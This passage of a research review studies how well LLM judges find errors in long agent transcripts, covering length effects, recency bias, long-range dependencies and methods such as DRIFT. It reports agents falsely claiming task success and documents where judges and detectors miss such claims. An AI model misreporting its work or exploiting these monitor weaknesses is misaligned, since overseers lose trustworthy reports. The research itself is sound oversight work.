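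The accuracy of single-call judges and earlier diagnostic methods dropped from 35–50% on short runs to below 15% on long ones. Accuracy was also lower on the type of task with longer runs. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, named the critical step in 42% to 53% of τ²-Bench runs, which average 29 steps, but in only 7% to 17% of SWE-Bench Pro coding runs, which average 120 steps.

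Some of that gap arises because a random guess is less likely to be right in a longer run. The best τ²-Bench score, 52.5%, is about 15 times the chance rate for a 29-step run, while the best SWE-Bench Pro score, 17.4%, is about 21 times the chance rate for a 120-step run. Relative to chance, the judges did no worse on the long runs. The kind of task also affects accuracy when length is the same. On GAIA runs that also averaged 29 steps, the seven models scored only 20% to 35%.

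Longer runs also contain more errors that could distract a judge from the critical one. Three annotators marked every error in 50 failed runs with 1,373 steps in total. They found 381 errors, an average of 7.6 per run, and longer runs had more. Each run had one critical error. Of the other 331 errors, 62% were later repaired by the agent, 31% persisted to the end, and 7% were never repaired but had no consequences. A judge that names one of these instead of the critical error scores zero, even though the error is real.

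People found the long runs harder too. Their agreement on the critical step, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), was 0.91 for τ²-Bench and 0.67 for the longer SWE-Bench Pro runs. The correct answers are therefore less certain for the longer runs.

Qi and colleagues also truncated the single-call judges' inputs, so these judges did not always receive the whole run. The fall in accuracy on long runs therefore combines the effect of reading more text with the effect of losing some of it.

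Their own method, also called TRAJDEBUG, works in stages:

1. A model prepares three versions of each step: one in full detail, one summary and one brief note.
2. The judge checks each step in full detail alongside the task instructions. It sees the two previous steps as summaries and everything earlier as brief notes. It may record an error only if it can quote both the mistaken commitment and the text that the commitment contradicts.
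3. The judge groups errors that violate the same instruction or fact. For each group, it decides whether the agent later corrected the mistake and whether it affected the outcome.
4. The judge picks the critical step from the errors that did affect the outcome, including those whose repair used up more than half of the run.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the method raised the accuracy of the underlying model, Qwen3 235B, from 17.4% to 24.4% (from 15 to 21 of 86 runs). The method also lost accuracy as runs got longer, but less steeply. On the longest runs in the whole collection, its accuracy stayed above 20%, compared with about 14% for the best alternative.

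Difficulty can cause drops of a similar size. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) divides runs of research agents into an easy and a hard set. GPT-5.4 found the first error in 21.5% of the easy runs and 5.0% of the hard ones.

### When more text helps

Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *ObjexMT*, found the opposite trend. They gave six models 2,817 conversations in which a user pursued a forbidden goal over several turns without stating it. The model had to state the goal in one sentence, and GPT-4.1 compared its answer with the true goal. Across four length groups, from under 1,500 characters to over 4,000, accuracy rose with length for all six models. The largest gain came between the second and third groups, at about 2,500 characters.

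The task explains much of the difference. Clues to a user's goal can appear in any turn, so a longer conversation may contain more of them. If each turn has a 10% chance of revealing the goal, a reader has a 41% chance of seeing at least one clue in 5 turns and a 65% chance in 10. An inserted error, however, stays in one place while the text around it grows. In the refund conversation, if the customer complained throughout about slow service, a judge would find it easier to identify her main complaint after 60 steps than after 10. But she names her original card only once, so further steps add no evidence about it.

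The conversations were also very short. At roughly four characters per token, the longest group starts at about 1,000 tokens, which is less than one step of the refund conversation. Even if a model reads 1,000 tokens slightly less well than 400, the extra clues in a longer conversation can easily outweigh the loss.

The rise may also reflect where the conversations came from. Average accuracy was 24.3% on conversations that software had generated to hide the goal, 57.0% on a mixed set and 80.9% on conversations written by people. If the human-written conversations tended to be longer, accuracy would rise with length even if length had no effect. Kim and colleagues' results do not separate the two explanations, but they show that a longer transcript is not necessarily harder to judge when the added text is evidence.

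### Moving the error

Natural runs are a poor guide to the effect of position because their errors are unevenly spread. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) collects runs by AI agents on scientific tasks. In 68.1% of the 116 runs that contained an error, the first error came at the first tool call. A judge that always named the first call would score 68.1% without reading anything, while random guessing would score about 7% and always naming the last step would score zero.

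In other collections, errors occur at different points. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which examined 95 failures of multi-agent systems, found that faults entered early. In Qi and colleagues' new benchmark, critical errors often came in the middle of the run or later, after the agent had gathered information. Fan and colleagues found many first errors at step 1 in HotpotQA and GAIA, but later ones in τ²-Bench. A judge that tends to blame early steps would therefore score well on some of these benchmarks and poorly on others, regardless of how well it read the transcripts.

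A proper test therefore moves the same error to different places. The type of error has to stay the same because judges detect some types much better than others. In Ghafouri's short medical-records runs, six judges averaged a discrimination of 0.83 to 0.93 on wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but only 0.45 on misreported clinical values. Agents usually report values after looking them up, so in natural runs a judge's weakness on misreported values could look like a weakness on late steps. Ghafouri recorded the step of every inserted fault but did not break down the results by position.

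Few experiments appear to have varied where errors occur in agent transcripts. In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on step-by-step reasoning about medical questions. They added wrong steps either before or after correct chains of two to five steps. A judge based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then rated the resulting chains on qualities such as coherence, evidence and hallucination.

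The study combined these ratings into one score:

V = 1 / (1 + e^(−10S))

S is the weighted average of the good qualities minus the weighted average of the faults. V runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Chains with the wrong steps at the start averaged a V of 0.540, and those with the wrong steps at the end averaged 0.477. Late errors therefore lowered V more, but the formula magnifies the difference. Near the middle of the scale, a change of 0.025 in S moves V by 0.063, the whole gap between the two conditions.

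Zhu and colleagues offer two explanations: the judge may give more weight to what it read last, or a bad ending may undermine the sound reasoning before it. Only the first would be a bias, because a lower score is reasonable when a doctor reasons correctly and then adds wrong steps that change the diagnosis. Wrong steps before a complete and correct chain may do less harm, because the chain can still reach the right conclusion.

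Another analysis in the same study found that an early step mattered most. Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of chains that were identical up to a point, after which one had an extra step. Adding a second step changed the score most, by an average of +0.26, while the average effect of later steps fell from +0.08 at step 3 to +0.01 at step 5. These were natural steps of varying quality rather than one error in different places, so the result doesn't contradict the first, but it shows that a position effect can depend on what a study measures.

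The experiment also did not test errors in a middle position, and it measured how far the score fell, not whether the judge noticed the error. It therefore gives no estimate of how likely a judge is to catch an error like the one at step 31 of 60.

### Which results hold up

| Study | Length range | Judges | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Group averages of 2.7 to 15.8 steps | 20 | Step accuracy on the longest quarter | Down 3.8 to 13.5 points |
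| Fan and colleagues | Same | 20 | First-error accuracy on the longest quarter | Down 10.8 to 21.7 points |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 21,000 to 7.5 million tokens | 8, of which 3 could not take the SWE-bench logs | Location accuracy | Correlation with length of −0.38 |
| Madvil and colleagues | Averages of 287,000 and 617,000 tokens, before exclusions | 3 | Location accuracy | From 26–34% to 0–7% |
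| Madvil and colleagues | Same | 3 | Category F1 | From 0.24–0.43 to 0.33–0.50 |
| Qi and colleagues | Dataset averages of 9 to 120 steps | Single-call judges and earlier diagnostic methods | Critical-step accuracy | From 35–50% to below 15% |
| Kim and colleagues | Under 1,500 to over 4,000 characters | 6 | Accuracy in stating a hidden goal | Up in each longer group |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2 to 5 steps, plus added wrong ones | 1 | Quality score with wrong steps first or last | 0.540 first, 0.477 last |

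The fall in localisation is the most consistent result, appearing in customer service, research and coding, and with models from several companies. Whatever the cause, a developer who asks a single-pass judge to name the faulty step should expect fewer correct answers on long runs. The fall is weaker evidence that judges read long transcripts badly, because extra candidate steps, competing errors, truncation and miscopied codes could each explain part of it. The drop in step accuracy reported by Fan and colleagues is more informative, since the number of steps doesn't affect the odds of labelling any one of them correctly. But that drop may still reflect the fact that a larger share of the long runs failed.

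Adding filler to a fixed transcript avoids most of these problems. Martin and Roger (2026) found that frontier models classifying coding transcripts missed target actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of unrelated activity. Length itself therefore probably affects detection, at least at extreme lengths. None of the studies in the table reports discrimination at different lengths, so we can't tell from them how much more often a judge would pass the 60-step refund conversation than a 10-step version with the same error.

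## Do judges give too much weight to the final messages?

The agent ends the refund conversation by saying it issued the refund as the customer asked. A judge that passes the transcript may have relied on that message, but this alone wouldn't show that the judge gives too much weight to whatever comes last.

### Recency, trust and late evidence

A judge with recency bias gives the same words more weight at step 60 than it would at step 20. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the term differently, for judges that favour answers labelled with a recent date. A judge may also trust a closing claim because of its content rather than its position. A judge that accepts the agent's final report of success without checking it might accept the same report at step 32.

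Sometimes a judge should give the end more weight, because late steps often reveal the outcome. Suppose the customer complained at step 58 about receiving store credit, and the agent moved the money to her card at step 59. The judge should use those two steps to decide whether she got the refund she wanted. Some tests are designed to grade only the ending. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of crisis support, grades the last reply in each multi-turn conversation.

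Researchers can look for these effects in three ways. One is to regress the overall rating R on the ratings of the individual turns:

R = β₀ + β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ + … + β_T r_T + ε

Here r₁ to r_T are the turn ratings, ε is the remaining error, and a larger β means that a turn's rating predicts the overall rating more strongly. Larger β values for late turns could reflect recency bias or better evidence in those turns. The second test removes or replaces the closing message to show whether the verdict depends on it. The third test moves the same content to an earlier position, which comes closest to isolating recency bias.

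The regression also needs reliable turn ratings. In *DistressBench*, the Fleiss' kappa for agreement among clinicians was 0.64 on final-turn labels but only about 0.03 on turn-by-turn labels, so the benchmark withdrew its turn-by-turn analysis. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) notes that consecutive turns aren't independent, so treating each turn as a separate data point overstates the evidence. A regression with one row per conversation avoids that mistake, but correlated turn ratings still make the individual coefficients imprecise.

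### A possible recency bias in people

Smith, Hsu and colleagues ran this regression on human ratings in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with one of four chatbots for six messages each. They marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like and interesting, then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on similar qualities. Ratings of later replies generally had larger coefficients, which Smith and colleagues describe as a possible recency bias.

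The first replies were often greetings, though, and a rating of "Hi, how are you?" is weak evidence of a chatbot's quality. The raters also gave their overall score immediately after the last reply, and psychologists have found that recency effects are stronger when people judge without delay. They have also found that first impressions can have extra influence. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a dialogue benchmark, cites work by Gooding and Grefenstette for the claim that early turns disproportionately shape how people perceive an interaction.

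The comparison with language models is also loose, because the crowdworkers had to remember a conversation they had taken part in, while a single-pass judge has the whole transcript in its input. A model could still give more weight to late text, but human-like forgetting would not be the reason.

### When agents falsely report success

The largest study of misleading closing messages, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), examines trust in those messages rather than their position. It defines false success as a mismatch between an agent's claim that it completed a task and the state of the environment. For example, an airline agent might announce a $686 refund that does not appear in the database.

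Advani collected 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-Bench, produced by eight models. The benchmark's software had already checked whether each run ended in the correct state, and 1,730 had not. Text patterns then sorted the failures by their closing messages:

- **False success (616 runs):** the agent claimed completion, with phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed".
- **Honest failure (753 runs):** the agent admitted that it could not do the task, handed the customer to a person or asked whether to proceed.
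- **Ambiguous (361 runs):** the message matched both sets of patterns or neither.

The patterns matched human judgment in 91.5% of 200 false successes and honest failures. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. They made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check and change the state. Telecom was the only domain with this feature, so the study can't show that the customer's access caused the difference.

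The refund conversation would count as a false success because the run failed and the agent said in its closing message that it had issued the refund. But the patterns used for labeling don't check whether the claimed action is the one that went wrong. An agent could truthfully report a refund, fail the task because of a different mistake, and still be labeled a false success.

### Five judges and five prompts

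Advani gave five judges a set of 295 runs, with roughly equal numbers of false successes, true successes and honest failures. Each judge said whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was, and Advani converted the answers into suspicion scores. The AUROCs below measure how well those scores separated false successes from true ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Prompt condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
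|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| Closing message removed | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Agent's messages removed | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn-by-turn review | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Task specification added | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

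The first five rows are the main prompt conditions. In the last, three judges received the benchmark's own specification, including the expected actions. No combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did no better than the others. With about 100 runs in each group, an AUROC near 0.6 has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so the results are too imprecise to rank the prompts reliably.

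Newer models can do better, though not consistently. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested four judges on 1,240 complete conversations from the earlier τ-bench. Discrimination was 0.47 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.24 for both Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and 0.14 for GPT-6 Sol. A yes-or-no verdict with a discrimination of 0.47 has an AUROC of about 0.74. But the failed runs in this test included honest failures, which are easier to recognise, so the result doesn't show how well Opus 5.5 detects false success.

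### Why removing the closing message doesn't rescue the judges

Removing the closing message raised AUROC for four of the five judges, but by an average of only 0.03 across all five. That gain is too small for trust in the closing message to be the main problem. Removing all of the agent's messages helped even less on average. Most of the difficulty must therefore come from deciding, based on the requests, tool calls and results, whether the agent did the right thing.

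Advani nevertheless attributes the judges' failure to confident closing language. Three judges scored runs with such language 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for "completed" than runs in which the agent admitted failure. The judges also gave false successes higher suspicion scores than honest failures in only 18% to 30% of comparisons. This is partly reasonable, because an agent's admission is good evidence that it failed. But the pattern held even when the judges couldn't see any of the agent's messages, so the closing words can't be the whole explanation. Agents may also act differently in honest failures, for example by making fewer changes before giving up.

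A smaller experiment tested the closing message more directly. GPT-4o rewrote the endings of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. Among the 45 with explicit signs of failure, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judges, each changed their verdict on 11, or 24%. A false claim can therefore change a verdict when nothing else changes, although it usually didn't here. The sample is small, and a control with reworded but still honest endings would show how many verdicts change because of rewording alone.

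Even an honest closing message can also omit most of what an agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 coding sessions and found that agents' reports on their own work mentioned about one action in eleven. In Mohammadi's refund test, the judge that was given only replies likewise couldn't detect any fault that left the reply unchanged. Removing the closing message eliminates one source of error but doesn't help the judge verify the actions the message omits.

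Some apparent errors may also arise because the judge and the benchmark define success differently. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 successful conversations by one of Li's two agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 31.7% of those cases, the judge's explanation cited a rule against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The benchmark's database check doesn't test for that rule, so the judge may have read those transcripts correctly but applied a stricter standard.

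### Does a long list of actions look like success?

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in simulated apps such as email, payments and shopping. These agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so the labels don't depend on the agents' wording. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such a report, the agent claimed success. This figure covers only the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure.

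Three judges read the lists of API calls (the agents' requests to the apps) from 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. GPT-4o had the best AUROC, 0.537, when given a checklist with the rule that read-only calls can't complete a task that requires a change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.368 with the calls alone, 0.289 with the task description added and 0.274 with the checklist.

The AppWorld scores measure something different from the τ²-Bench scores because every AppWorld run in the test had failed. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would answer no every time and, if equally confident each time, would score exactly 0.5. Sonnet's lower scores mean that it found honest failures more suspicious than false successes, not that it couldn't tell failure from success.

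Advani's explanation is that judges mistake a large number of actions for completion, even when the actions only looked things up. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how the judges' scores changed with the number of calls, and the average run lengths only partly fit the explanation. On hard tasks, false successes averaged 51 calls and honest failures 34, so a judge that equated more actions with completion would trust the false successes more. On the easiest tasks, false successes averaged 23 calls and honest failures 37, so the same judge would trust the false successes less.

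If the effect is real, it matters for long transcripts in general. Sixty steps of successful tool calls could make a judge more likely to pass the refund conversation, even if none of them involved the refund. Adding the same filler to the faulty transcript and to the version without the fault would test this. If the judge treats the amount of work as a sign of success, it should flag both less often.

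### A detector that counts words

Advani also trained simple classifiers to detect false success. One used decision trees to classify transcripts by their words and word pairs, giving less weight to common ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-Bench tasks it hadn't seen in training. Classifiers trained on AppWorld call sequences reached up to 0.95, but they had to separate false successes from honest failures, a different task from the judges'.

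The paper reports that, when flagging 10% of τ²-Bench runs, the detector found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison is misleading because the reported precision, 50% for the detector and 58% for the judge, implies that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test runs but 45% of the judge's. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. The detector still has the higher AUROC, 0.83 against 0.64, and AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes.

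The detector also takes about 1 millisecond per transcript instead of 4 seconds. But it learns which words and actions tend to accompany false success and doesn't check whether a claim is true. Its AUROC fell to 0.67 when it was applied across the airline and retail tasks without retraining, and rewriting honest failures to sound confident changed 20% of its verdicts on them. Advani recommends using it to choose which runs people should review, and warns that agents trained to evade it would require further defences.

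### A randomised test of closing messages

Li tested how closing messages affect reviews of patches, which are proposed code changes. Three judges assessed patches for 100 software issues in three versions: the patch alone, the patch with the agent's own final message, and the patch with a message the same agent had written about another issue. Tests run on the code had already shown which patches worked.

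When the agent's own message was added, the share of failed patches that judges accepted fell by 1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.5 for GPT-5 mini, and rose by 0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero, and the 95% intervals ruled out average increases of more than about 3.5 points. The unrelated messages had no clear effect either.

Closing claims therefore don't mislead judges in every setting. The judges here could see the finished product, while a judge of a long transcript has to reconstruct what the agent did. They also made many errors without a closing message. In Li's main experiment, which showed only the patches, the three judges accepted failed patches at median rates of 40% to 66%. This fits the result on τ²-Bench, where judges still struggled after the closing message was removed.

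### Direct evidence of recency bias is sparse

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) contains the closest test of position in whole conversations. Ivry and Watanabe took 100 safe dialogues of 3 to 10 turns and made versions with one unsafe turn at every possible position. Judges scored each dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). For each judge, Ivry and Watanabe compared how much an unsafe first turn lowered the score with how much an unsafe last turn did.

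For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between the two positions was 0.310, which is large compared with its overall score drop of 0.457. For Qwen2-Audio, the gap was only 0.029 with transcripts alone but 0.294 with transcripts and audio. These averages ignore the direction of the gap, so they show that position mattered but not that late turns counted more. GPT-4o also rewrote the unsafe turn to suit each position, so its content differed between positions.

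Other results are mixed or indirect. Late wrong steps had a larger effect in Zhu and colleagues' medical-reasoning experiment, but this may not be a bias. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that a judge's average score for individual turns closely tracked its score for the full conversation. This is some evidence against the last turn dominating, but it could also happen if turns within a conversation tended to score alike.

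In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) studied how a judge's earlier verdicts affect its later ones in the same chat. A history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers shifted the next verdict in the same direction by about five percentage points on average. Five such answers had the same effect whether they came at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end, or spread throughout. This task differs from judging one conversation, but the result shows that later text doesn't always have more influence.

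The data for a better test may already exist. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted one flaw in a known turn of one of two conversations and asked 21 judges to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. They mainly rank the judges and compare types of flaw, but comparing accuracy across turns would show whether judges notice late flaws more easily.

The evidence that judges of long agent transcripts have a recency bias is weak so far. The human study doesn't rule out other explanations, and the closest experiments on models use short dialogues or reasoning chains. The evidence that judges sometimes trust a false closing claim is stronger, but Advani's and Li's results suggest that this explains only some of the judges' errors.

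### Testing the refund conversation

The regression would be of little use here. Without a very large number of conversations, an experimenter could not estimate a separate weight for each of the sixty turn ratings and would have to group the steps into, say, six blocks of ten. A rater who saw only the block containing step 31 would have no reason to mark it down, because the customer's instruction is in another block. The regression would then use ratings that don't reflect the error.

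Editing the transcript is more informative. The experimenter makes each change below to both the faulty transcript and its clean version, to measure how well the judge tells them apart.

| Change | What higher discrimination would suggest |
|---|---|
| Remove the closing message at step 60 | The claim of success was hiding the error |
| Replace it with "Is there anything else I can help with?" | The same, without making the conversation look unfinished |
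| Move the claim to just after the refund and end with an exchange about another order | The claim had more influence because it came last |
| State at the end where the refund actually went | The judge can use clear late evidence |

Removing the ending may just make a judge more likely to flag any transcript, faulty or clean. It would then catch more of the faulty ones without getting better at telling the two apart.

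Moving the claim helps separate the effect of recency from that of trust. If the judge accepts the claim just as readily in the middle of the transcript, position isn't the problem. Discrimination may also stay near zero without the claim but rise when the judge is told plainly where the money went. In that case, the judge can recognise the mistake but fails to connect the refund at step 31 with the instruction at step 4.

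## Can judges catch errors that depend on distant steps?

To catch the refund error, a judge has to connect the refund at step 31 with the customer's instruction at step 4. Long-range dependency violations like this one come in several kinds and have no agreed minimum distance between the two steps.

### Kinds of violation

| Kind | Earlier passage | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| Broken user constraint | The customer says that the refund must go to her original card | The agent refunds her to store credit |
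| Stale fact | The customer replaces her old address with a new one | The agent sends a return label to the old address |
| Contradicted tool result | An order lookup returns a price of $80 | The agent tells her that the item cost $60 |
| Skipped policy step | The agent's instructions require an eligibility check before any refund | The agent issues a refund without the check |

With stale facts, the judge must also work out which earlier statement still holds. If the customer had changed her mind at step 20 and asked for store credit, step 31 would be correct, and a judge that remembered only step 4 would wrongly mark it as an error. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade whole trajectories, lists failure to track changing constraints among the recurring problems it found. It suggests that judges reward completed tool calls even when an update has made them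 irrelevant.

When an agent skips a policy check, the transcript contains no faulty text to find, so the judge has to establish that the check appears nowhere before the refund. Software can sometimes do this more reliably. Mohammadi wrote a rule requiring the refund agent's tools to run in a fixed sequence. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, and flagged none of the clean scripted runs. But when a language model acted as the agent, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the main rule-based checker had passed.

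### Why reading both passages isn't enough

A judge of the refund conversation has 60 places to look for an error visible in a single step, but an error in the relation between two steps could be in any of 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs, and the steps in most pairs are unrelated. A language model doesn't test the pairs one by one, but it still has to connect the right two steps.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* with agents that review legal documents. They planted 73 numerical conflicts in the files, such as two different revenue figures for the same company, and asked the agents to report any warning signs. Single agents retrieved both figures in 50.2% of cases but flagged the conflict in only 16.2%. The agents weren't told to look for conflicting numbers, so they may have noticed some conflicts without reporting them.

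In another set-up, workers read separate parts of the files and reported to a lead agent, which could not read the files itself. The final report flagged 34.2% of conflicts when one worker had read both figures, but 10.0% when different workers had read them. Single agents flagged 22.5% of the first group of conflicts and 18.9% of the second, so differences in difficulty explain little of the gap.

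A worker often left out one of the figures. Even when both figures reached the lead, it flagged only 6 of 35 conflicts if they came from separate sources, compared with 52 of 72 if one source supplied both. That comparison may exaggerate the effect of splitting the evidence, because a worker that passed on both figures may already have pointed out the conflict.

### How far apart cause and symptom lie

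*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* measured how long faults took to surface in 88 failed runs from Who&When, a public collection of multi-agent failures. For each run, it counted the steps between the earliest fault that led to the failure and the symptom, defined as the failing final output or the end of the run. The median distance was 5.5 steps, the mean 17.9 and the maximum 126.

The distance depends heavily on the length of the run. The median distance was 5 steps in the algorithm-generated runs, which typically had 9 steps, and 18 in the hand-crafted runs, which typically had 33. Across all 88 runs, the median distance was 67% of the run's length. Misread or dropped observations took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for invented facts.

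In the refund conversation, this distance is the 29 steps from the wrong refund to the false closing message. The study didn't measure the earlier gap, which here is the 27 steps from the customer's instruction to the wrong refund, but it did record whether a run contained evidence against the fault. Of 95 failed runs, including 7 from a second collection, 68 contained such evidence, and in 32 of those it was already there when the fault occurred. So in about a third of the failures, as in the refund conversation, an agent went against something already in the transcript.

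Agents acted on the contradicting evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. A judge reading those transcripts would also have had the evidence.

Claude, Anthropic's model, located the faults, and the study did not measure how well it agreed with human annotators using the same protocol. In 66% of the short runs but only 45% of the long ones, the fault Claude located was within one step of the mistake that people had marked as decisive. Claude and the people were answering slightly different questions, but the distances in long runs are still less certain.

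### A judge on a deployed ordering agent

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared an automated judge with human review of an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms. Software generated the test conversations, which had 5 to 9 customer turns each. An analyst read the messages and tool calls and recorded a problem as a pattern only if it recurred.

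In one batch, the analyst found nine patterns and the automated system caught two, or 22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%. In an overlapping batch of 100 conversations, the analyst confirmed 23 defects and the system caught none. Zhang, Wang and Lei then rated how well the judge caught different problems:

| Problem | Context needed | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic, or reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
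| Wrong price or total | One turn and the cart's contents | Low |
| Item in the cart that the customer didn't order | Several turns | Low |
| Order placed without confirmation, or confirmation ignored | Several turns | Very low |
| Case still treated as escalated after the customer says "never mind" | Whole conversation | Almost none |
| Agent loses track of which order the customer is confirming | Whole conversation | Almost none |

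In one conversation, the customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about the coffee, then tells the agent to confirm the order. To check the agent's response, a judge has to look back three turns to find the order and its price.

The ratings fit the idea that errors are harder to catch when the evidence is spread out, but they are qualitative, with no recall figure for each row. These conversations are also short, so if the judge missed relations between turns, transcript length was probably not the main reason.

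### Does a narrow rubric explain the misses?

The judge scored brand voice, personalisation and understanding of the customer's intent. Across all batches, the human reviewers confirmed 30 patterns. Fifteen fell outside these categories and concerned tracking the cart, respecting confirmations and budgets, recovering from problems, and safety.

The judge could also write a note about a suspected bug, and did so in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or the confirmation, and the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice. The narrow rubric therefore explains why the judge put these problems in the wrong category.

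The system caught none of the 23 defects because the study's headline recall was based on a pass/fail verdict that ignored the rubric scores. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or failed a hard-coded check, so adding a rubric category for cart errors would not have changed any verdict. Because the developers set up the verdict this way, the zero recall doesn't measure how well the model reads.

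The judge's notes don't show that it reads well either. Zhang, Wang and Lei sorted the notes by keyword and didn't match each one with a confirmed defect. The judge suspected a bug in 57% of conversations, whereas two people who independently labelled a sample of 80 found defects in 19% and 11%. People miss defects too, but many of the judge's notes may have been false alarms.

A direct test would be to add the missing categories, let them affect the verdict, and judge a labelled set of conversations again. Zhang, Wang and Lei leave this to future work. They predict that the new categories would correct the labels but recover few of the errors that span several turns.

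In the closest controlled comparison, which used Mohammadi's short refund runs, a judge that saw every step did worse when asked only about the reply. A narrow question can therefore make a judge miss errors even when the relevant passages are close together. Broader instructions also have a risk, because Fan and colleagues found that judges sometimes mark correct steps as wrong by applying constraints that don't exist.

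### Recording claims and checking them

Instead of relying on the judge to connect distant passages as it reads, some methods make it keep a record. They differ in detail, but the general procedure has four stages:

1. Record claims, constraints and the current state, each with its step number.
2. Link each entry to the later steps that use it or should obey it.
3. Check whether each later step agrees with the entry.
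4. Trace any conflict back to the step where the error began.

DRIFT, the method proposed in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, applies this procedure to research agents. It divides a run into spans, groups of consecutive steps with one goal. A first model call lists the agent's claims. For each claim, it records where the claim appears, where it first affects the answer, which later spans use it, and whether the agent is still exploring it or has committed to it. The distinction between exploring and committing matters because agents follow many leads that they later drop. In the annotated runs, only 2.9% of retrieval spans contained an error, compared with 60.5% of decision spans.

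The next stage rates the evidence for each important claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. The last stage flags the spans where the agent commits to a poorly supported claim or builds on it.

In one run, an agent had to identify a snooker match from clues that included the year the loser turned professional. It settled on the 2021 UK Championship final in span 1 without checking all the clues, and in span 7 it used the winner's year instead of the loser's. Judges without DRIFT mostly flagged only span 7, where the contradiction is visible. With DRIFT, Claude and DeepSeek flagged span 1 and the three later spans that built on the mistake, matching the human labels.

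The paper's benchmark, TELBench, contains 1,000 runs, each with at least one error and an average length of 12 spans. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall for the faulty spans, and "direct" means the model judged the run without DRIFT.

| Model | F1: direct | F1: DRIFT | First error, easy runs: direct | First error, easy runs: DRIFT | First error, hard runs: direct | First error, hard runs: DRIFT |
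|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 16.0% | 34.5% | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 21.5% | 29.8% | 5.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 54.9% | 15.7% | 32.2% | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 20.5% | 27.2% | 8.5% | 9.0% |

DRIFT used 1.6 to 4.7 times as many tokens as direct judging, but extra computation alone doesn't explain its advantage. With three of the four models, the general-purpose agent Claude Code used more tokens than DRIFT but scored 15 to 30 F1 points lower. Some of the gain may come from how the annotators defined errors. They included spans that rely on an earlier mistake, which DRIFT specifically looks for, while a direct judge may flag only the original mistake.

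Finding the first error remained difficult, with at most 12% accuracy on the hard runs. Tracing an error to its origin is evidently hard even in short inputs. In direct judging, GPT-5.4 used about 6,000 tokens per run, one-fifteenth the length of the refund transcript.

### Following an error through the steps

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that links steps instead of claims. DeFA first connects steps that belong together by convention, such as a tool request and its result. A model then adds links where one step uses information from another. DeFA processes long runs in segments, showing the model the current segment in full and summaries of the others. Within each segment, the model picks out suspicious steps and traces where their information came from and what it affected. A final call chooses the critical step, which is also the target in Qi and colleagues'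 test.

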